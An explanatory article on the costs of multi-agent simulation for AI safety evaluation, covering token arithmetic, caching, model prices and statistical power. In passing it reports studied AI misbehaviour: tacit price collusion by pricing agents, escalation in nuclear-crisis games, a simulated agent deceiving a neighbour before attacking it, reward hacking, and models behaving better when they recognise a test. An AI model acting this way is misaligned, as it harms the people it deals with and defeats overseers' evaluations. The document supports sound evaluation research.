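# Compute and token costs as a limit on simulation-based safety evaluation of AI

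## What is a simulation-based safety evaluation, and what does it spend money on?

In a simulation-based safety evaluation, researchers place AI models in an artificial setting, such as a market, a town or an international crisis, let them act for many turns, and record what goes wrong. The models are large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Providers charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. A simulation with a dozen participants and hundreds of turns involves a great deal of text, so cost limits how many simulations a research group can run, which models it can use and how long each simulation lasts.

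The participants are agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops. It has a role, a memory and a set of actions it can take. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) divides the loop into three steps: the agent plans how to make progress, acts on its surroundings, and observes the result before planning again.

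### Why researchers test agents together

Testing each agent alone would be cheaper, but a group can fail even when every member passes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute this to the agents' histories. What an agent does depends on the messages it has received and the changes it has seen, so after several rounds it may behave quite differently from how it began. There are too many possible histories to test one prompt at a time, so the practical alternative is to let the agents interact and observe what they do.

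Pricing is a well-measured example. In the standard economic model of two sellers with identical goods, each undercuts the other until the price falls to cost, and most conventional pricing algorithms end up near that point. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in the same market. Agents that read the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a price every period kept prices above cost when playing against copies of themselves. Agents that read only summaries and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods let prices drift down towards cost. Both designs used the same broad class of models, so inspecting only the model and its prompt would have missed what decided the outcome. In a related market with differentiated goods, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history were the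 two individual changes that lowered prices most. In earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues, summarised in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), agents also priced above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small differences in the prompt changed how far above.

Other group failures involve no temptation. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) tested honest, competent agents on scheduling meetings for up to seven professors and students. One agent with all the information could have solved each task, but when few slots were free, the groups had trouble agreeing on times. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes experiments in which individually unbiased agents settled on a strongly biased shared convention. It also covers GovSim, a simulation of cooperation over shared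 resources, in which most models failed to reach a sustainable outcome.

Claims about deception in groups have weaker support than the pricing results. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a self-described manifesto, argues that agents that avoid deceptive coalitions in isolation may form them once they can communicate, which is a reason to test this experimentally.

### Societies, games and simulated users

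The best-known society of agents is Generative Agents, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Its 25 residents each have a persona and a memory, and they hold conversations, pass on news and organise events without a full script. Among later platforms, AgentSociety has more than 10,000 agents, and OASIS, a social media simulator, supports up to a million, partly because many of its agents are inactive at any moment and many actions involve no call to a language model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a general trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour.

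Strategic games are narrower because the players, legal moves and payoffs are fixed in advance, which makes outcomes easier to count. Bichler's market is one example. Another is the game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they chose from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal in any of the 21 games, though the models did sometimes reduce the level of violence.

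In another kind of test, one model plays the user or the environment for another. One example is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). An auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, then writes the target model's instructions, plays the user, and invents the results of any tools the target tries to use. In the running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a person at the start of a manic episode who wants help emptying a savings account and driving to Nevada. If the target urges caution, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a softer request. A judge model then scores the transcript.

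Petri therefore runs several models but normally tests only one. Its library includes scenarios about collusion between agents, but in the standard tool the auditor writes the supposed partner's messages. Such a scenario can show that a model will collude with a scripted partner, but not what two real agents would do together. *A multi agent extension for Petri* changes this by letting the auditor run several targets and pass messages between them. Results from standard Petri are best treated as single-agent evidence, and they are useful here because Petri's documentation is unusually open about where the effort goes.

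### One turn, step by step

At the start of each turn in Payne's crisis game, software assembles the text that an agent will read, which consists of its role, the scenario, the available actions and a memory of the opponent's conduct. The memory gives recent moves more weight than old ones, except that major betrayals do not lose weight over time. The model reads this text as tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. Providers charge by the token. Text that the model reads counts as input tokens, and text that it reads again may qualify for a discount as cached tokens.

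Next the model writes, and these output tokens have their own price. Payne asks for a reflection on the situation, then a forecast of the opponent's next move, then a decision. The decision consists of a public signal and a private action, which need not match. The games produced about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or roughly 2,400 words a turn (1,200 for each player), not counting anything the models read.

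Once both players have chosen their actions, the program updates the world. In a pricing market, a formula calculates sales from prices, which costs almost nothing. Other designs use another language model to narrate what happens next, which adds to the number of tokens used. Memory can also require more model calls. Each resident of the Generative Agents town keeps a record of its experiences, which the system condenses into general reflections and uses to plan the next actions. According to van Duijn and colleagues, agents without this memory system lose coherence within hours of simulated time. They add that running even three active agents in a variant of the town is computationally demanding.

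Every agent repeats the cycle until the simulation reaches its horizon, which is its length in turns, steps or simulated days. A run is one complete simulation with all its agents.

A person or a model still has to judge whether anything harmful happened. Human readers give more trustworthy verdicts but cost far more than a judge model, so many studies use the model and check it against a sample of human verdicts. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFESEARCH*, a single-agent test that inserted an unreliable, model-written web page into real search results. The judge model's verdicts matched human verdicts more than 95% of the time. Reid and colleagues advise repeating this check whenever the task, the links between agents or the underlying models change.

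Judging often costs less than one might expect. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* identifies the auditor, which is not the model being tested, as typically the largest user of tokens in Petri, because it rereads the whole conversation at each turn, while the judge reads the transcript once.

### The budget identity

Language models produce text partly by chance, so two runs of an identical setup can end differently. Researchers therefore repeat the run, and each independent repeat is called a seed. (In Petri's documentation, a seed is the written scenario and a repeat is an epoch.) *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that reporting only a few striking runs makes it easy to overlook instability across seeds and prompts.

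A condition is one of the setups under comparison, such as one model or one set of market rules. The same condition can have several versions, with the instructions reworded or the same conflict moved to a different company. Versions matter because group behaviour can depend on small details. Reid and colleagues even treat an agent with a reworded prompt as a different agent, and suggest rewording prompts on purpose to see whether a result holds.

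The cost of a study is then a product:

total cost = conditions × versions of the setup × seeds × cost per run

The last term includes the number of agents, the horizon and the price of tokens. Suppose a group has $2,000 and each run costs $10, so it can afford 200 runs. The figures are invented. Each row below shows a way to spend exactly $2,000.

| Conditions | Versions | Seeds | Cost per run | What the group gives up |
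|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | $10 | Any check on whether the wording produced the result |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | $10 | A precise failure rate for any single version |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | $10 | Nearly all information about chance variation within a version |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | $40 | Three-quarters of the runs, in exchange for longer or larger ones |

Published studies make these choices very differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared models by running 181 scenarios once with each of two auditor models, which gave 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored every transcript, for 1,086 scores per target. Nearly all of that effort went into variety, and no scenario was run twice with the same auditor. Using three judges shows how much judges disagree but adds no new target behaviour. Even a single pass is large. The full default audit in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* runs more than 170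 scenarios of up to 30 turns each, or about 5,100 turns at most, and Meridian Labs warns users of a "non-trivial API spend".

Bichler and colleagues chose more repetition and less variety. They used ten seeds for each pairing of their summary-reading agent with a conventional algorithm, and five runs for each variation in how the agents received information and set prices. They describe testing every combination as infeasible. Five yes-or-no design choices alone would make 32 conditions, and changing the model or the opponent would add more. Five runs were few for some comparisons, and single runs varied so widely that the researchers treat the results as evidence about the mechanism, not as precise estimates of its size.

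The simulations also differed in length. The conventional algorithms ran for ten million periods. Against those algorithms, the agents that set a price every period ran for at most 300 periods, and the agents that revised their pricing every 25 periods ran for 2,000, or about 80 revisions. Cost only partly explains the difference, since many conventional algorithms learn slowly and need many periods. Revising less often did, however, allow a much longer simulation with fewer decisions by the model.

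The terms of the identity can't always be separated in practice. Petri's auditor makes up new user replies and surrounding data in each run, and *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this makes repeats of a scenario hard to compare. Someone who pays for ten runs of one scenario therefore gets something closer to one run each of ten versions of it.

### How far results carry over to deployed systems

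External validity is the extent to which a finding holds outside the test that produced it. Safety simulations have one advantage here over simulations of human society, which use language models in place of people. A safety simulation can use the same model, instructions and tools that a company plans to deploy. Most of the doubt about its external validity comes from the artificial environment around the agents.

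Reid and colleagues list simplifications that make testing feasible but can hide failures. Researchers may test one agent in isolation, give it fewer tools than it will have in use, replace the real task with a toy game, stop after a short time, or feed it tidy, structured information. Most of these also save tokens, so a tight budget encourages choices that weaken the result. Spending more on realism helps only up to a point, because a detailed simulation may resemble businesses in general but still be very hard to match to the particular business that will use the system.

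Reid and colleagues propose correcting for this with a safety factor. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of simulated runs, the estimate for deployment is *p* × *n*, where *n* is a judgement and is larger the less one trusts the simulation. A 2% failure rate with a factor of 5 becomes 10%. If no failure occurred, the estimate is zero whatever the factor, and Reid and colleagues warn against reading a clean record as proof of safety. For rare failures, they recommend inserting a fault or a hostile agent rather than paying for many more ordinary runs. This costs less and can show that a failure is possible, but it gives little information about how often the failure would arise unprovoked.

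Models can also recognise a test and behave better because of it. The evidence on this comes from single-agent audits. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it was to tell Petri transcripts from real use. In audits for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), giving the auditor genuine system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so for that behaviour the less realistic audits seem to have produced much the same result. This may not hold for collusion or escalation among several agents. Genuine codebases and system prompts are also long, and each model that reads them uses more input tokens, which raises the cost of the run.

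## What does one multi-agent run cost?

In a long run with many agents, most of the money is spent on input tokens. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the software resends each agent's instructions and memory at every turn. If the agents share one conversation, each agent's input also includes everything the others have written, so the number of tokens grows much faster than the number of agents or turns.

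### How the input tokens add up

Suppose *N* agents interact for *T* turns. Each agent has a fixed prompt of *p* tokens, which contains its role, the rules and the actions it can take. On each turn it also writes *m* tokens, which every agent can read from the next turn onwards. By the start of turn *t* the group has written *Nm*(*t* − 1) tokens, so on that turn each agent reads

*p* + *Nm*(*t* − 1)

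Over the whole run, the fixed prompt adds *Tp* tokens per agent. The history adds *Nm* times the sum 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*T* − 1), and that sum equals *T*(*T* − 1)/2. Multiplying by the number of agents gives the total:

input tokens = *N*[*Tp* + *NmT*(*T* − 1)/2]

The agents write only *NTm* tokens. The history term grows as *N*² and approximately as *T*², so doubling either *N* or *T* makes it about four times as large.

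In an example run, ten agents each have a prompt of 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) and write 200 tokens per turn for 100 turns. Over the run, each agent reads 200,000 tokens of prompt and 9.9 million tokens of history. The group reads 101 million tokens and writes 200,000, or about 500 tokens read for each one written. The table compares this example with three variations.

| Agents | Turns | Memory | Input tokens | Output tokens |
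|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | Full history | 101 million | 0.2 million |
| 20 | 100 | Full history | 400 million | 0.4 million |
| 10 | 200 | Full history | 402 million | 0.4 million |
| 10 | 100 | Last ten turns | 21 million | 0.2 million |

In the last row, the history stops growing after turn 11, so each later turn adds the same amount to the total. If the memory were full from the first turn, the total would be 22 million.

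The formula assumes that every agent reads everything, as in a group chat. Agents read less if they talk in pairs or see only their neighbours, and more if they have tools. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the definitions of its browser tools take up about 6,600 tokens, which would more than quadruple the fixed prompt in the example but add only 6.6 million tokens to the run. Long documents in the shared history can add far more. Anthropic estimates that a research paper in PDF form contains about 125,000 tokens. If one agent pasted such a paper into the conversation on the first turn, all ten agents would read it on each of the 99 remaining turns, adding about 124 million tokens, more than the rest of the run combined.

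### Caching and current prices

The first time an agent sends a passage, the provider adds a small surcharge to store the processed version in a cache. When the agent sends the same passage again, the provider reads it from the cache at a fraction of the normal price. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens for ordinary input, $20 for output, $5 for writing to a cache that lasts five minutes, and $0.20 for reading from it.

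Without caching, the ten-agent example costs $404 for input and $4 for output, or $408 in total. With caching, the write price applies once to each agent's prompt and once to the new text in each turn. These writes total 2 million tokens across the group and cost $10. The other 99 million input tokens are cache reads, which cost $19.80. With $4 for output, the run costs about $34, one-twelfth of the cost without caching.

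Even at the discounted price, cache reads make up nearly 60% of that bill. This fits Anthropic's remark, reported in *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026), that cache reads account for most of the cost of work by agents.

The saving depends on agents reusing cached passages before they expire. If every passage expired first, the write price would apply to all 101 million tokens, and the run would cost $509, more than with no caching. A cache that lasts an hour avoids this at $8 per million tokens written, and the run would cost about $40.

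The cost also depends on how the software manages memory. Caching works only for text that matches an earlier prompt from the start. An agent that keeps only the last ten turns drops the oldest one each time, so everything after the fixed prompt shifts and the provider has to process it again. In the example, the ten-turn memory cuts the price without caching from $408 to $88. With caching, it costs about $80, more than twice the $34 for the full history, although the agents read only a fifth as much. A designer who shortens the memory to save money should therefore check the cached price first. Trimming the history less often, and in larger blocks, preserves more of the caching discount.

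Anthropic also halves its prices for requests that customers submit in batches and collect later, and this discount combines with caching. Simulations can make little use of it while running, because no agent can take its next turn until it has seen the previous one. Many runs could advance together, one batch per turn, but a 100-turn simulation would have to wait for 100 batches, one after another. Anthropic excludes its own hosted agent sessions from the discount because they are "stateful and interactive". Batches are much better suited to judging finished transcripts.

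Prices differ a hundredfold between models. The table below shows the main prices per million tokens in autumn 2026 and the cost of the ten-agent example without caching. The prices for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model at its release in September, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Those for GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model, and GPT-6 Luna, a small model for routine jobs, are the rates OpenAI lists for its ChatGPT Work and Codex products. The Luna rates match the developer prices in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

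| Model | Input | Cached read | Output | Example run, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $1,020 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $408 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $204 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $0.10 | $5 | $102 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $10 |

In November, Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger Anthropic model than Opus 5.5, costs $8 for input and $40 for output. At those prices, the example run would cost $816 without caching.

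Headline prices can be a poor guide to the cost of a run when agents re-read a lot. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much as Opus 5.5 for ordinary input but five times as much for cached reads. With caching, the example costs about four times as much on Astra ($134) as on Opus ($34). OpenAI also doubles Astra's input and cache prices for prompts above 272,000 tokens. This surcharge never applies with ten agents, because the longest prompt is 200,000 tokens, but with 20 agents it applies from turn 69. Anthropic charges ordinary rates on its recent models for prompts of up to a million tokens.

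Small games are cheap at any of these prices. The models in Payne's nuclear-crisis games wrote about a million output tokens across the whole study, which would cost $21 at the Opus 5.5 price, excluding input tokens.

### A real bill: the CIVA study

Few safety studies publish their token counts. An exception is *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a simulated community called CIVA to test how individual agents' values affect what happens to the group.

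CIVA's main experiments start with 25 residents and three factories. Each resident needs about one unit of resources a day and starts with about eight, enough to survive about a week without income. Together, the factories can produce at most 25 units a day. Workers at the same factory share its output equally, so each gets little if there are too many of them, but a factory with too few workers is inefficient. Every day, residents review their situation, send messages, reply to the ones they receive, choose actions and write a short summary for their memory. They can give resources away, create a new resident, propose a merger of two factories, or attack. A successful attacker takes the victim's resources and permanently removes the victim from the simulation.

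Zhang and colleagues changed the agents' values with a few sentences in the prompt, telling them to embrace or reject one of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power or tradition. They tested these 20 conditions and an unmodified baseline, all with OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. The main measure was the average population over the run, relative to its starting size.

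Communities whose agents rejected benevolence or security quickly collapsed. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low, while conformity made little difference. When agents rejected tradition, the population boomed briefly and then levelled off. Counterintuitively, agents told to reject power did not build a thriving community, because they resisted hierarchy so firmly that they had little incentive to expand. One agent without benevolence picked out a weaker neighbour, sent it misleading messages to lower its guard, and then attacked.

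Zhang and colleagues ran each condition three times. They did the same for each step of a second experiment, which varied the share of agents holding a value from 0% to 100% in communities of 15. They also ran three simulations with benevolence and three without in communities of 100, and repeated the main comparisons with a Mistral model. Removing benevolence also caused harm in the larger communities, and the Mistral results followed a similar pattern, so that finding rests on more than one set of three runs. The claims about tipping points are weaker, because the main text puts the sharp change for rejecting benevolence at about 25% of agents, while the appendix puts benevolence's abrupt changes at around 50%. The study used prompts to impose values on agents in a world of scarcity, and it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary model would behave this way.

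The researchers report 312 runs across all experiments, with 1,141,826 requests and 1.32 billion tokens, about 96% of them input. The paper prints the total cost as "$37,37", almost certainly a misprint for $3,737. At GPT-4o's standard prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the input costs $3,159 and the output $578, which add up to that amount. The average is about $12 a run.

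CIVA kept its runs affordable by limiting how much its agents remembered. An average run lasted 46 days with 16 agents alive and made about 3,660 requests, or five per agent per day, one for each step of the daily routine. The average request contained only about 1,100 input tokens because agents remembered only three days of summaries, a limit Zhang and colleagues chose partly to save computing costs. If each agent had re-read the community's entire written history once a day, that history alone would have come to about 66 million tokens per run by the formula above, compared with the actual average of 4 million tokens of all kinds.

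Outcomes also affect the cost of a run, because agents stop making requests when they die. A community that collapses in its second week costs much less to simulate than one that survives to day 100. In this kind of simulation, a cost estimate based on a pilot under harsh conditions will therefore be too low for runs under peaceful conditions.

### The same tokens at current prices

With the same number of tokens and no caching, a CIVA run would cost about $20 on Claude Opus 5.5, $50 on GPT-6 Astra and $0.50 on GPT-6 Luna. The full set of 312 runs would cost about $6,200 on Opus and $155 on Luna. Caching would help less than in the ten-agent example because the requests are short.

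These conversions assume that a different model would use the same number of tokens, and it probably wouldn't. Models split text into tokens differently, write at different lengths and make different choices, which in CIVA also changes how many agents survive. *Morpheus.AI* (Chandratre, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides a measured comparison, though from single agents that built models of living tissue and not from a safety study. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $3.74 per run on average and GPT-6 Luna $0.32. Within individual studies, Sol typically cost 10.8 times as much as Luna, although its list price is 20 times Luna's for both ordinary input and output. Cached reads cost only ten times as much on Sol, so heavy re-reading could explain much of the difference, as could Luna using more tokens for the same job. Dividing the Sol bill by 20 would have underestimated the Luna bill by nearly half.

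Reasoning tokens are the largest source of error in such conversions. Many current models write intermediate steps before they answer. CloudZero, which sells cloud-cost software, notes that providers charge for this text at the output price even if the customer never sees it. Vonk reports that customers can no longer turn this reasoning off in Opus 5.5. GPT-4o did not write such steps, and CIVA's agents wrote only about 50 tokens per request. If Opus 5.5 added 500 reasoning tokens to each request, the price of a CIVA run would rise from $20 to about $57.

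In the ten-agent example, 1,000 reasoning tokens per agent per turn would add $20. That is a small increase on the uncached cost of $408, but it would raise the cached cost from $34 to $54. Output tokens therefore make up a much larger share of the bill with caching.

### What other simulations cost

The software that runs a simulation can affect its cost as much as the model does. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated the everyday lives of ten people, at work and at home, using both their own system and Concordia, an established framework in which a language model acts as game master and decides what happens when agents act. Both systems started from the same scenario and scheduled 420 actions over seven simulated days. Gong and colleagues estimate that the run cost $102.69 with Concordia and $6.83 with E2Sim.

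| Simulation | Agents | Length | Cost per run | Cost per agent per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVA, GPT-4o | 16 on average | 46 days on average | $12 | $0.016 |
| E2Sim | 10 | 42 time slots | $6.83 | $0.016 |
| Concordia, same scenario | 10 | 42 time slots | $102.69 | $0.24 |
| Worked example, Opus 5.5, cached | 10 | 100 turns | $34 | $0.034 |
| Worked example, Opus 5.5, not cached | 10 | 100 turns | $408 | $0.41 |

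The comparison is limited because Gong and colleagues built the cheaper system, ran each system once, and studied the consistency of simulated lives, not safety. The outputs also differed, since Concordia sometimes resolved several pending steps in a single action, while E2Sim tracked them separately. Still, the fifteenfold gap for the same number of actions shows that cost depends heavily on how many calls the software makes per action and how much text it sends with each.

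Slow software can also make a run lose the caching discount. The Concordia run took about ten hours, or 14 minutes per time slot, so text in a five-minute cache could easily expire between slots. E2Sim took less than two minutes per slot.

### Judges, failed runs and pilots

The finished transcript in the ten-agent example contains 200,000 tokens. Reading it once with Opus 5.5 as the judge costs $0.80, or $0.40 in a batch, and using three judges costs $2.40 without batching. A judge that re-reads the transcript so far after every turn, to stop a run as soon as something goes wrong, reads 10.1 million tokens. This costs about $40 without caching, which is more than all ten agents cost with caching. Caching reduces the judge's cost to about $3.

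Checking the judge takes human time, which no token count includes. In CIVA, GPT-5 labelled the logs in three-day windows for seven behaviours, such as betrayal and deception. Zhang and colleagues then checked 30 windows by hand and found no errors. They do not state whether their token total includes the labelling. Chandratre and colleagues had experts score 225 runs of an earlier version of their test, then compared those scores with their automatic scorer's. The two sets agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.93.

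Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agents, such as a provider outage or an exhausted quota. Chandratre and colleagues repeated these from the beginning with a fresh budget. If the agent ran out of time or produced an invalid file, they counted the run as a result and did not repeat it. Safety studies need the same distinction, because a run that breaks down when the agents stop cooperating may be what the researchers are looking for. When a run does have to be repeated, a later failure wastes more money. Without caching, the ten-agent example has used a quarter of its input tokens by turn 50, so a crash halfway wastes about $100 and a crash near the end about $400.

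Researchers also pay for runs that don't appear in the main results. CIVA's main comparison covers 20 conditions and a baseline. At three runs each, that takes 63 of the 312 runs, or about $750 of the $3,737 at the average price per run. The rest went to follow-up experiments, checks and some exploratory runs that are not in the main text.

Multiplying up the cost of a short pilot run badly underestimates the budget for a full run. In the example, the first ten turns use 1.1 million input tokens and cost $4.80 without caching. Multiplying that by ten gives $48, but the full 100 turns cost $408. A researcher can avoid this error by recording the tokens used on each turn of the pilot and fitting the growth formula to them.

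## How many runs does a safety claim need?

If 30 runs produce no failures, a research group can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Telling a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes nearly 400 runs, half in each condition. These are all counts of runs, and a study that counts agents or messages instead can look many times larger than it is.

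### Why the run is the unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is one independent observation. In a simulated market with ten sellers, each seller's price depends on what the other nine did earlier. If one early price cut starts a price war, all ten sellers end up with low prices because of the same event. Treating those prices as ten independent observations is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends finding the level at which random variation is independent, which in simulation studies is usually the seed. Researchers should then reduce each run to one number and analyze those numbers.

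How much the wrong count exaggerates the evidence depends on how alike the agents in a run are. Let *m* be the number of agents in a run and *r* the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the agents' average is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be if they were independent. This factor is the design effect, and dividing by it gives the number of independent observations that the agents are worth:

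effective number = *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

For ten agents with a correlation *r* of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the ten count as about 1.8 independent observations. Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective number of observations cannot exceed 1/*r*. With the same correlation, a thousand agents count as slightly less than two. If the outcome describes the whole group, such as whether a community collapses, each run gives one observation, however many agents take part.

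Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) measured this correlation in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They put eight copies of one model in each run, gave them private briefs about how to divide a budget, and let them talk for 30 rounds. Before and after, every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The answers shifted about twice as much as those of agents that had the same briefs but no conversation. Agents that wrote the same amount alone also shifted, so conversation was not the only cause, and the difference between them and the talking agents was small enough that it could have been chance.

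The correlation within runs was low, between −0.079 and 0.129. At the upper end, the design effect was 1.91, so eight agents gave about as much information as four independent ones. The 0.5 in the example above is an assumption, so researchers should estimate the correlation from their own data. It would probably be higher for something the agents decide together, such as a price, than for an unrelated questionnaire.

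Extra agents can still make each run's average steadier, and a large, consistent effect can show up in about a dozen runs. In one of the two budget scenarios, all eight runs with conversation had higher averages than all five without. Only one of the 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five puts the eight highest averages together, so the *p*-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if conversation made no difference) is 0.0008.

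Three runs per condition, the number used in the CIVA study, are too few for this kind of test. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so as Zheng and colleagues point out, the two-sided *p*-value cannot fall below 0.10 even if the groups do not overlap. With four runs per condition, it can reach 0.03. Other tests can give smaller values from three runs, but they assume a particular shape for the variation between runs, which cannot be confirmed from three runs.

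Some simulation studies use more runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, each covering 30 days with identical settings and a different seed. The researchers calculated confidence intervals across runs and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods from Voat, a real forum.

The same reasoning applies to tests in which an attacker adapts to the target. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or seed and no shared state.

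### Rare failures and clean records

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To interpret a clean record, one looks for the failure rate at which *n* clean runs would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives the exact 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The costs below are based on $20 a run, roughly the price of a CIVA run on Claude Opus 5.5.

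| Runs | Upper bound if none fails | Chance of seeing a 10% failure | Chance of seeing a 1% failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 1% | $20 |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 10% | $200 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 96% | 26% | $600 |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% | 95% | $6,000 |

Ruling out a failure rate one-tenth as high costs about ten times as much. Kaur calculates that it takes 2,995 trials without a failure to rule out a rate of 0.1% and 29,956 to rule out 0.01%. Running those trials in simulation would cost about $60,000 and $600,000, respectively.

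A clean record can also help to decide between two particular failure rates, such as 1% and 0.5% of runs. Each clean run multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.995/0.99, so thirty clean runs multiply them by only 1.16. By Kaur's figures, doubling the odds takes 138 clean runs and raising them tenfold takes 458.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes more runs than bounding it, because precision depends on the number of failures observed. The estimate's relative error is about one divided by the square root of that number, so an error of 20% requires about 25 failures. At a true rate of 1%, that means 2,500 runs, or $50,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers the same problem in single models, where 2,000 sampled responses typically contained no failures. The proposed method makes the failure more common by partly reversing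 what fine-tuning did to the model's output probabilities, measures the higher rate, and uses it to estimate the original one. This requires control over those probabilities, which users of hosted models rarely have. It is also unclear whether the failure rate of a group of agents would change as predictably.

Provoking the failure takes fewer runs than waiting for it, provided the provocation separates safe systems from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine, so even odds become nine to one. If the attack also succeeds against 85% of safe systems, the factor is only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe systems therefore isn't enough to make an attack informative. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting a hostile agent into a simulation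 to test for rare failures. Researchers who do this also need to know how often the agent would defeat a system they consider acceptable.

### Comparing two conditions

Many safety claims are comparisons: one model colludes more than another, or a new rule reduces violence. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive. For two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of runs needed in each condition is

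*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from those two conventions. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it makes the study roughly four times as large.

| Failure rates | Runs per condition | Total runs | Cost at $20 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 36 | 72 | $1,440 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 | 392 | $7,840 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 864 | $17,280 |
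| 0.5% and 1% | 4,670 | 9,340 | $186,800 |

In each of the last three rows, one rate is double the other, but telling the lowest pair of rates apart takes 24 times as many runs as telling the highest pair apart. All 312 runs in the CIVA study together would have been too few for a single comparison between a 10% rate and a 20% rate.

Single-agent benchmarks also run too few trials, even though each trial costs much less. Kaur estimated the power of eight test suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and found that it ranged from about 15% for a suite with 250 prompts to 59% for one with 2,100. The largest suite would therefore miss this twofold difference about four times in ten, and the smallest would miss it more than eight times in ten, so "no significant difference" is poor evidence that two models are equally safe.

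Graded outcomes, such as an average price or the size of the surviving population, need fewer runs than yes-or-no ones. The number of runs depends on how large the difference between conditions is relative to the ordinary variation between runs. A difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per condition, or $640 in total. Half a standard deviation takes about 63 per condition, or $2,520 in total. But the claim then has to be about the graded outcome, since we can't tell from a lower average population how often communities die out.

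### How much do identical runs vary?

The best measurements of this come from single agents that write code. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, February 2026) reports on 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automatic tests for the solutions. The study combined three models, two scaffolds (the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools) and two settings for temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. It ran each of the 12 combinations on the full benchmark ten times and used 25.58 billion tokens, about 19 times as many as CIVA.

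Most published scores come from a single pass through such a benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the gap between a configuration's best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A reported improvement of two or three points could therefore be luck.

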